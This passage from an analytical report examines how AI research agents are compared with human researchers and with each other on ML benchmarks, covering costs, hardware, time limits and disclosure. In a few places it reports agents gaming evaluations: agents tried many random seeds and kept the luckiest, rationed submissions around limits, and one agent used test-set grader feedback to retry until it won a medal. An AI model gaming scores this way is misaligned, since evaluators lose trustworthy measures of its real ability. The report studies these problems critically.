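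Wen, Qiu and colleagues came fairly close to this design in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (April 2026). They studied how to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. The score is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 within five days.

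The agents had less elapsed time but worked 800 hours in total, about seven times the 112 hours that the two researchers put in if each worked eight hours a day. At the $150 an hour that Chen and colleagues paid, the researchers' time would cost $16,800, not counting whatever computing they used. That is close to the roughly $18,000 that Wen and colleagues spent on the agents' model calls and computing.

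The two people also worked only on tuning existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones and had the researchers' code for the existing methods as a starting point. Each agent started from a different research direction. The result therefore shows that the agents improved a lot on well-tuned existing methods, but not what two people would have achieved if they had spent the week looking for a new method.

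The agents could also have their predictions scored as often as they liked, and Wen and colleagues caught them trying many random seeds and keeping the luckiest. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours, because the agents rationed their submissions under looser limits.

The winning method carried over to mathematics and coding data. But when the team tried another of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half a point, within the noise. A comparison on a single dataset can therefore favor the side that has more chances to fit its method to that dataset.

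### Reference times

An evaluator who doesn't run people and agents side by side can instead estimate how long a skilled person would need to reach a certain result. Anthropic, for example, estimates that a 4× speedup on its model-training task would take a skilled person four to eight hours. *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about 3× on this task in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52× in April 2026.

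A reference time gives readers a rough sense of a task's difficulty and is easy to reuse with each new model. It can't show how far ahead of people an agent is once the agent passes the reference point. A 52× speedup is 13 times as large as a 4× one, but a person wouldn't necessarily need 13 times as long to reach it. On its kernel task, for instance, Anthropic estimates that a 200× speedup takes a person only eight times as long as a 4× one. To find out how long a person would need to reach 52×, Anthropic would need to have people work well past eight hours.

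Task length refers to how long a task takes people, not how long it takes the agent. When Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.6 managed 12-hour tasks, it means tasks that take people 12 hours. An agent could finish such a task in one hour or in thirty, at very different costs.

Anthropic has also compared single decisions. It took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had gone down an unproductive path. It showed different Claude models the work up to that point and asked each to propose a next step. A separate copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had chosen better. It favored Claude Opus 4.5 over the researcher 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64% of the time.

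This test gives the agent and the human researcher the same record of the session, but it includes only moments when the researcher chose badly. Anthropic says the comparison is therefore not like-for-like, and uses the test to track progress between models. A fairer test would also include moments when the researcher chose well.

### The best published result

The human standard can also be the best published result. Hambardzumyan and colleagues found that AIRA2 beat that standard on six of the 20 research tasks in AIRS-Bench.

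A published record is a demanding standard because it is usually the best of many attempts by many groups, who could take as long as they liked. An agent that beats it in a day or two may have done something that no single researcher in the field has done. But the record can be out of date. If researchers lost interest in a dataset several years ago, an agent may beat the record just by applying a newer model, which a competent person could also do. Papers don't usually report how many hours or failed experiments led to a result, so evaluators usually can't match the agent's budget to the human one.

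A published record therefore works well for deciding whether an agent has produced something new and useful, but poorly for comparing the agent with a typical researcher, who doesn't hold the record on most tasks either.

### Twenty-eight researchers and five agents

The August 2026 study by Chen and colleagues is the clearest case of human researchers working under conditions that differed from the agents' in known ways. It covers ten kinds of misbehavior in language models, and its 28 human researchers submitted 30 ideas for seven of them. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten kinds of misbehavior.

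For each problem, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposes a training method, trains a small model for about 30 minutes on one H200, gets a score and tries again. The agents can read each other's results and reuse each other's code. On each benchmark, the score measures how far the method moves the model from its untrained result (0) to a perfect result (1). The overall score is the geometric mean over three to five benchmarks, so it is zero if even one doesn't improve. A method is disqualified if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

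The human researchers had up to eight hours to write a proposal. Chen and colleagues then implemented it, trained the model three times with different random seeds and scored it the same way. The human researchers couldn't see the result and revise their idea.

The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, after an average of 6.4 hours. Anthropic, which employs part of the team, says it views the result less as a direct comparison than as evidence for a division of labor in which Claude finds promising methods and people refine them.

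The human researchers were at a serious disadvantage because they could not revise their ideas. On three of the seven problems, no human idea both preserved the model's general abilities and scored above zero. Sometimes a small change, such as a lower learning rate, might have fixed this. The agents also proposed methods that failed the check on general abilities, but they could try again.

The time it took the agents to catch up suggests that the best human ideas were often better than the agents' first ones. The agents scored roughly 150 methods per problem. If they spread these evenly over 48 hours, they had tried about 20 by the time they passed the best human idea. Comparing the human ideas with each agent's first proposal would be fairer on this point, and Chen and colleagues have the data to do it.

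The number of attempts can create a gap between people and agents even when both are equally good. If the quality of their methods follows the same normal distribution, the side that produces more methods is more likely to produce the best one.

| Number of methods | Expected quality of the best one, in standard deviations above average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 1.27 |
| 30 | 2.04 |
| 150 | 2.65 |

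Six researchers worked on deception, so on this assumption the agents' best method would beat the best human one by about 1.4 standard deviations. The agents' method would really be better, but only because they produced more ideas, not because their ideas were better on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' score also includes some luck, because it is the highest of many noisy results.

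The comparison also depends on which results are averaged. Anthropic's chart for deception shows the agents closing 85% of the gap and people closing 20%. The agents' figure is the average result of their best methods over several runs, while the human figure is the average of all six human proposals. Anthropic also says that Claude's best method did 20% better than the best human proposal. Depending on whether this means a relative 20% or 20 percentage points, the best human proposal closed about 71% or 65% of the gap, so the agents still did better, but by much less than in the chart.

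### Standards for a human baseline

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations of AI models, recommends that reports with a human baseline give the number of participants, their qualifications and how the evaluators recruited them. These reports should also describe the participants' resources and any differences between their test and the model's. A report without a human baseline should explain why one wouldn't be appropriate or feasible.

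These requirements would suit machine learning research equally well. Chen and colleagues meet many of them, including the most important one, by stating plainly that people couldn't revise their ideas. Kaggle's leaderboards give the number of teams but not their qualifications, hours or hardware.

The standard also requires a justification when the human result is neither a mean nor the same kind of statistic as the model's result. This requirement wouldn't apply to the deception chart, because the human figure there is a mean, even though the agents' figure comes from their best methods. A stricter rule would require the same statistic for humans and agents.

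Developers didn't consistently report such details in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from that spring with the standard. All three companies included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports.

Recruitment affects the result as much as the test conditions do. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their 28 participants may not represent the strongest researchers, and that people at leading AI companies may have more time, resources and incentive to develop good ideas. People paid only by the hour earn the same for an ordinary idea as for an excellent one. A bonus for the best result would bring their incentives closer to those of a Kaggle contestant or someone whose career depends on the work.

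Human participants also need time to learn the environment. An expert who has never used a particular cluster can spend an hour figuring out its job scheduler, while the agent's developers have usually solved such problems in advance. Chan and colleagues, for example, modified all three of their scaffolds to improve performance on MLE-bench, and provided seven extra competitions for developing agents. Evaluators could give people a similar chance to prepare by letting them practice on a separate task before the timed evaluation begins.

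Small samples make the human average very uncertain. If six people's scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of their average is about eight points, and the 95% confidence interval extends about 21 points in each direction. An agent would need a large lead to show that it is better than the average expert. Recruiting more people narrows the interval, but it also tends to raise the best participant's score, so readers need to know how many people took part to interpret a claim that an agent beat "the best human".

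### Equal conditions and best conditions

Even a well-run baseline has to choose between giving both sides equal conditions and giving each side the conditions in which it works best.

Giving an agent and a person equal conditions tests whether the agent could replace the person in a fixed setting. If a laboratory has one GPU free for a week and wants to know whether a person or an agent should use it, the comparison should give each of them one GPU and one week. The result applies only to that setting. It doesn't show what the agent could do by running many copies, or what the person could do by spending months on the problem or asking a colleague for advice.

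Comparing agents and people under their best conditions tests economic substitution, meaning whether an employer would get more research for its money from agents or from people. Each side should be free to spend its budget as it likes. The agents might run hundreds of cheap attempts in parallel, while the people might take longer, run fewer experiments and use AI assistants freely. The two sides don't need the same hours or hardware, but the evaluator has to count all the costs.

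The study by Chen and colleagues is closer to the second kind of test, although the people in it worked in conditions far from their best. Five agents running for 48 hours cost at most $960 in model calls, and 150 half-hour training runs take 75 GPU-hours. At a hypothetical $3 per GPU-hour, the total is $1,185, slightly less than the cost of one person's eight-hour proposal. This total excludes the cost of scoring the methods and of building the benchmarks, which the agents relied on much more than the people did.

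An employer might also get the best results from people and agents together. Chen and colleagues tested one version of this by comparing 30 runs that started from the human ideas with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. Wen and colleagues, however, found that giving each agent a different direction led to faster progress and a higher final score, because agents without one soon converged on the same few methods. The value of human guidance therefore seems to depend on the problem or on how the agents share their work. Neither test let people keep correcting the agents as they worked.

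The cost of checking the work can decide which side is cheaper. If someone repeats an attempt until one succeeds, the expected cost of a success is

$$\text{cost} = \frac{a + c}{s}$$

where $a$ is the cost of an attempt, $c$ is the cost of checking it, and $s$ is the chance that it succeeds. Suppose an agent's attempt costs $100 and succeeds 10% of the time, while a person's costs $1,200 and succeeds 80% of the time. If a program can check the results for almost nothing, a success costs $1,000 with the agent and $1,500 with the person. If an expert has to spend an hour on each check at $150, the agent's cost rises to $2,500 and the person's only to about $1,690. The agent is then the more expensive choice, even though each of its attempts costs a twelfth as much.

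## Can published scores be compared when settings differ?

Public leaderboards rarely give every agent the same machine and deadline, although doing so should make two agents easier to compare than an agent and a person. Each team usually runs its own agent on its own hardware and submits the result. The MLE-bench leaderboard has entries from many teams and records some of their settings, so it shows how much these differences can matter.

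### The MLE-bench leaderboard

Chan and colleagues recommend giving an agent 24 hours per competition on a machine with one A10 GPU, and running the whole benchmark at least three times. They ask teams that use a different time limit or hardware to report it. On their leaderboard from early 2026, 19 of the 26 entries ran for 24 hours, six for 12 hours and one for 36. The table has a column for running time but none for hardware or internet access.

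Two entries with the same score can have different running times. PiEvolve and MLEvolve, which both run mainly on Gemini 3 Pro, each won medals in 61.3% of attempts, but PiEvolve took 24 hours and MLEvolve took 12. In its 12-hour entry, PiEvolve won medals in 52.0% of attempts, so MLEvolve is about nine points ahead at equal time.

The 36-hour entry, Neo, won medals in 34.2% of attempts. Its developers disclosed neither the model nor the source code, so outsiders can't estimate how much the extra 12 hours helped.

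Five entries have missing runs, which Chan and colleagues count as failures. This can lower a score but never raise it. It can also make the other statistics hard to interpret, as with the entry from the company Leeroo. *MARS* (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists how often each agent produced a valid file, beat the median contestant and won a medal. All three rates are 50.7% for Leeroo, so every valid file on record won a medal. The paper's own agent, also called MARS, produced a valid file in 98.7% of attempts and won medals in 56.0%. Perhaps Leeroo submitted only its successful runs, and the rest counted as failures.

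The next table lists the hardware used by ten agents, according to the MARS and Pro² Agent papers and *ScienceFlow* (2026), which describes an agent from Huawei. Some of the results come from the teams' own papers rather than the leaderboard.

| Agent | Model | Medal rate | Time limit | GPUs | CPUs and RAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | 35.1% | 12 hours | One V100 | 12 vCPUs, 220GB |
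| InternAgent | DeepSeek-R1 | 36.4% | 12 hours | One A800 | 32 vCPUs, 230GB |
| Famou-Agent | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.6% | 24 hours | One A800 | 64 vCPUs, 500GB |
| Leeroo | Gemini 3 Pro | 50.7% | 24 hours | One H100 | 24 vCPUs, 150GB |
| ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale | 56.4% | 24 hours | Two RTX 4090s | 36 vCPUs, 252GB |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro | 62.7% | 24 hours | Two H100s | 48 vCPUs, 220GB |
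| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.3% | 12 hours | One H200 | Not listed |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 70.2% | 24 hours | Up to two, type not listed | 16–32 cores, 256GB |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 70.7% | 24 hours | One A100 | Not listed |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.1 Pro | 70.7% | 24 hours | One A100 | Not listed |

None of the nine agents with a listed GPU type used the recommended A10. Hardware alone doesn't explain the ranking, because the top two agents each had one A100, while MARS+ had two faster chips and scored eight points lower. But almost every row also has a different model, so the table can't show how much the hardware contributed.

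ScienceFlow's developers report that their agent beat MLEvolve, the strongest earlier result in their comparison, by 4.9 points, but it used a second GPU on some tasks. From their records of which tasks these were, they estimate that it would have scored 63.6% with one GPU. MLEvolve scored 65.3% on one H200 in half the time, so the second GPU could account for the entire lead. The estimate is rough because nobody reran ScienceFlow with one GPU, and an agent that knew it had only one might have found other ways to win some of the lost medals.

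### Different tests under the same name

Scores reported only in papers can be even harder to compare, because some teams change the task or the way they count successes. *DataMaster* (2026) reports medal rates on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easy competitions, but its agent starts each one with a working solution and may change only the data, not the model design or training script. Four tasks also share one GPU. This is a reasonable test of data preparation, but a medal won this way isn't equivalent to one won by an agent that had to write the whole solution itself.

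The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026) uses the same 22 competitions with a 12-hour limit, but reports the average share of human contestants that the model beat. Readers can't convert this figure into a medal rate without the result for each competition.

*Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) compares its agent's 77.3% on these competitions with leaderboard entries such as Famou-Agent 2.0, at 80.3%. The agent had half as much time per competition, which makes its result more impressive. But its score is based on 17 medals in 22 competitions, from a multi-phase campaign in which it accumulated skills, while the leaderboard score is an average over repeated runs. The gap between the two scores is equivalent to less than one competition.

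*Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) scores its system by the best medal ever recorded for each competition. Counting only the best of six attempts nearly doubled GPT-4o's medal rate in tests by Chan and colleagues. The system's developers could also see the official grades between versions, and those grades influenced what they built next. They disclose this and warn that their figure doesn't estimate the success rate of a single attempt. The leaderboard's rule on test-set feedback covers only what the agent sees during a run, so it wouldn't catch this use of grades.

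Comparisons on PostTrainBench have similar problems. Chen and colleagues gave their Pro² Agent 24 hours on an A100 and compared its score of 30.7% with official results from 10 hours on an H100, such as 28.6% for Claude Code with Opus 4.7. Even if the H100 were 2.4 times as fast as the A100, which would give both agents the same amount of computing, Pro² Agent would still have had 14 more hours to plan and write code. Its two-point lead is therefore weak evidence that it is the better agent.

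The benchmark has also changed. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* uses version 1.2, which averages over six target benchmarks instead of the original seven. Scores from the two versions shouldn't appear side by side without a warning.

### Disarray and the highest reported medal rate

The Pro² Agent paper (Chen et al.) calls its agent's medal rate of 76.0% in 48 hours the highest reported on the complete benchmark, although Disarray had already reached 77.8%. Following the official leaderboard, the paper leaves out agents that used test-set feedback. This fully explains the claim, because it excludes Disarray, the only agent on the early 2026 leaderboard with a higher score.

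It is harder to say whether test-set feedback explains Disarray's higher score. When both run for 24 hours, Disarray leads Pro² Agent by seven points. Hardware probably doesn't explain the lead, since Disarray also seems to have run on one A100. In the AIRA-dojo experiment, using test scores added 9 to 17 points on the easy competitions, so feedback could explain the whole lead. But AIRA-dojo's agents won fewer medals to begin with, so they had more room to improve.

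The table gives another clue by comparing Disarray's results at each difficulty level with ScienceFlow's. ScienceFlow had the same time limit, and its developers say it never saw test-set feedback.

| Competitions | Disarray | ScienceFlow | Disarray's extra medals per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 easy | 90.9% | 80.3% | 2.3 |
| 38 medium | 72.8% | 74.6% | −0.7 |
| 15 hard | 71.1% | 44.4% | 4.0 |
| All 75 | 77.8% | 70.2% | 5.7 |

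Most of Disarray's lead comes from the hard competitions, where no agent in ScienceFlow's main comparison won medals in more than 46.7% of attempts. Test scores might be especially useful there if the agents' own validation scores are less reliable. Disarray also combines four models from three companies, which could help most on hard problems. Running Disarray without test-score feedback would help separate the two explanations, but only its developers can do that because they haven't published the code.

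The exclusion also isn't applied consistently. The Pro² Agent table includes Kapso, the system behind Leeroo's entry. But according to the setup table in *MARS*, Leeroo's agent stops as soon as the official grading program reports a medal. This yes-or-no feedback from the test set lets the agent keep trying until a solution passes. Removing Kapso wouldn't change which agent ranks first, but its inclusion shows that reliably excluding such agents requires checking how each one works.

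The 76.0% also comes from a single run, and medal totals vary between runs of the same agent. ScienceFlow won 54, 53 and 51 medals in its three runs.

### Rerunning rivals in one environment

The most direct way to make scores comparable is to rerun the competing agents under the same conditions. *MARS* ran AIDE, AIRA-dojo and its own agent with the same models, and gave each agent 24 hours, one A100, 12 virtual CPUs and 220GB of RAM. AIDE and AIRA-dojo also have entries on the official leaderboard, but those entries used older models.

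| Agent | Official leaderboard | Rerun with Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rerun with Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 17.1%, with o1-preview | 23.1% | 32.4% |
| AIRA-dojo | 31.6%, with o3 | 24.4% | 37.8% |
| MARS | Not compared | 43.1% | 56.0% |

On the official leaderboard, AIRA-dojo is 14.5 points ahead of AIDE. When both use the same model and machine, the lead shrinks to 1.3 points with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.4 with Gemini 3 Pro. Each scaffold's score with Gemini 3 Pro has a standard error of 2.5 points, so even the 5.4-point lead could be noise. Someone comparing the scaffolds by their official scores would probably overestimate the difference between them.

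MARS's lead over both is much larger than the noise, but the rerun didn't make all conditions equal. MARS starts by searching the web for suitable model designs, which AIDE doesn't do. MARS's developers also chose the environment, and AIDE might have done better with the 36 virtual CPUs and 440GB of RAM that Chan and colleagues originally gave it.

Spending on model calls also differed. The MARS paper reports $60.50 for MARS and $39.00 for AIRA-dojo. To check whether this explained the result, the researchers ran MARS for only four hours. It won medals in 28.4% of attempts for $9.60, still better than AIRA-dojo's 24.4% after 24 hours. This is good evidence that MARS didn't score higher just by spending more.

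Reruns take a lot of compute. Running two rival agents with two models each, three times on 75 competitions for 24 hours each, would take up to 21,600 GPU-hours. Reruns are also possible only for agents with public code, and nearly half of the entries on the early 2026 leaderboard had none. The MARS paper therefore still lists official scores for six other agents, which ran on different hardware.

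*Praxist* (2026) ran every agent in its main table on the same group of machines. It does not show the public leaderboard's scores next to these results, because other teams ran those entries under different conventions. This allows fewer comparisons but makes them more reliable.

### Reporting scores at several budgets

A team can also report how its agent's score changes over time, so that readers can compare agents at any time budget the agents share. PiEvolve's two entries made this possible in the comparison with MLEvolve. ScienceFlow's developers published results for every hour of their runs on the easy competitions. The agent had won medals in 77.3% of attempts after 12 hours and 80.3% after 24, so halving its time would have lowered its medal rate by only 3 percentage points.

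A team can score an agent at several time limits with little extra compute by saving copies of its work during one long run and grading them afterward. But an agent that expects to have 24 hours may spend the first few on preparation, so its score after four hours can be lower than it would be with a four-hour deadline. Separate runs for each time limit avoid this problem but use more compute. For example, adding a 12-hour run to every 24-hour run increases the compute by half.

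Disk limits, like time limits, can affect scores. ScienceFlow saves versions of its working folder so that it can return to them later. Its developers estimate that with 32GB of disk space per task, its medal rate would have been 59.1% if it had stored complete copies. Storing only the changes keeps its rate at 70.2%.

A curve for one agent still doesn't show how that agent would perform on different hardware or with a different model. Testing every combination of three time limits, three hardware setups and three models would mean running the whole benchmark 27 times, so teams have to pick the few settings that seem most important.

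### Separating strategy from infrastructure

FML-bench separates an agent's research strategy from the infrastructure that runs its experiments. Every agent used the same model and ran the same number of experiments, so none could gain an advantage by running more at once. The agents could still use different numbers of tokens to plan each experiment. Zou and colleagues had to fit all six agents into a common framework, and the runs total roughly 9,000 to 10,000 hours.

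This design works well for testing which strategy chooses better experiments. But it doesn't measure how well a complete system uses its machines, which can matter a lot. ScienceFlow has a controller that decides when and where each training job runs and stops jobs that seem to be wasting time. Without the controller, its medal rate on the easy competitions fell from 80.3% to 69.7%. The size of the drop is uncertain because it comes from only three runs per version, but a laboratory choosing a system would want to know about it.

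A common scaffold can also favor some models over others. *MLExpert* (2026) tested three models of similar size on the easy competitions, using its own scaffold and Claude Code.

| Model | MLExpert's scaffold | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Nex-N2.5-mini | 47.0% | 36.4% |
| Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B | 39.4% | 47.0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 37.9% | 42.4% |

Nex came first with one scaffold and last with the other. The figures appear to come from three attempts at each of the 22 competitions, which would make each gap between Nex and Ornith only five or seven medals, so luck may have contributed. Still, an evaluator who used only one of these scaffolds would not have seen that the ranking might depend on it.

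*“LLM Agent Performance” Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) proposes two kinds of competition. One would compare models with a fixed scaffold and environment. The other would compare complete agents, and developers could improve any part of the system. This seems sensible, since people choosing a model need different information from people buying a finished agent. But the second competition would still need a shared limit on compute, or the team with the most GPUs would have an advantage unrelated to its agent's design.

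### Disclosure

All three remedies work better if teams disclose their settings. The paper that proposes two kinds of competition recommends reporting the scaffold and environment versions with every result, because scores are comparable only among agents that use the same versions.

We found no audit of how often papers on machine learning agents disclose their hardware, internet access or feedback. The closest is *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026), which found that only 61 of 134 submissions (46%) to SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering leaderboard, had a single usable label for the model. Some labels used different names for the same model, and others gave a web address. The audit didn't count the settings around the model, but they are probably no better documented.

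Hardware is relatively well documented for MLE-bench. The Pro² Agent paper gives a GPU type for 11 of the 14 rival systems it lists. Other settings are harder to find. For example, the MARS paper lists "Unknown" for whether InternAgent ran searches in parallel and whether it used a store of expert knowledge.

A report needs to state at least the following settings before readers can interpret its score. The second column gives one measured effect of each setting.

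| What to state | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Number and type of GPUs, and limits on CPU, RAM and disk | AIRA2 gained 15 points of percentile rank with eight GPUs instead of one, and looser CPU and memory limits added 6 points on Terminal-Bench |
| Time limit, time used, and any prompts to continue | GPT-4o won medals in 8.7% of attempts with a scaffold that kept it working, and in 4.4% and 0.8% with two that let it stop |
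| Internet access, blocked sites, packages and pretrained models | Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 87.1% to 73.0% on SWE-bench Pro without open internet access and the git history |
| Scores that the agent or its developers saw, and the data behind them | Test scores added 9 to 17 points to AIRA-dojo's medal rates |
| Starter code, baseline and reference solution | GPT-5.5 closed 8.1% or 29.6% of the gap on the speedrun's optimizer track, depending on the baseline |
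| Hints | o3-mini recovered 41% of the speedup with pseudocode and at most 20% without hints |
| Versions of the model and scaffold | Nex-N2.5-mini's medal rate was 47.0% with one scaffold and 36.4% with another |
| Number of runs, and how the score treats repeated, missing and disqualified ones | GPT-4o's medal rate was 8.7% for single attempts and 17.0% for the best of six |
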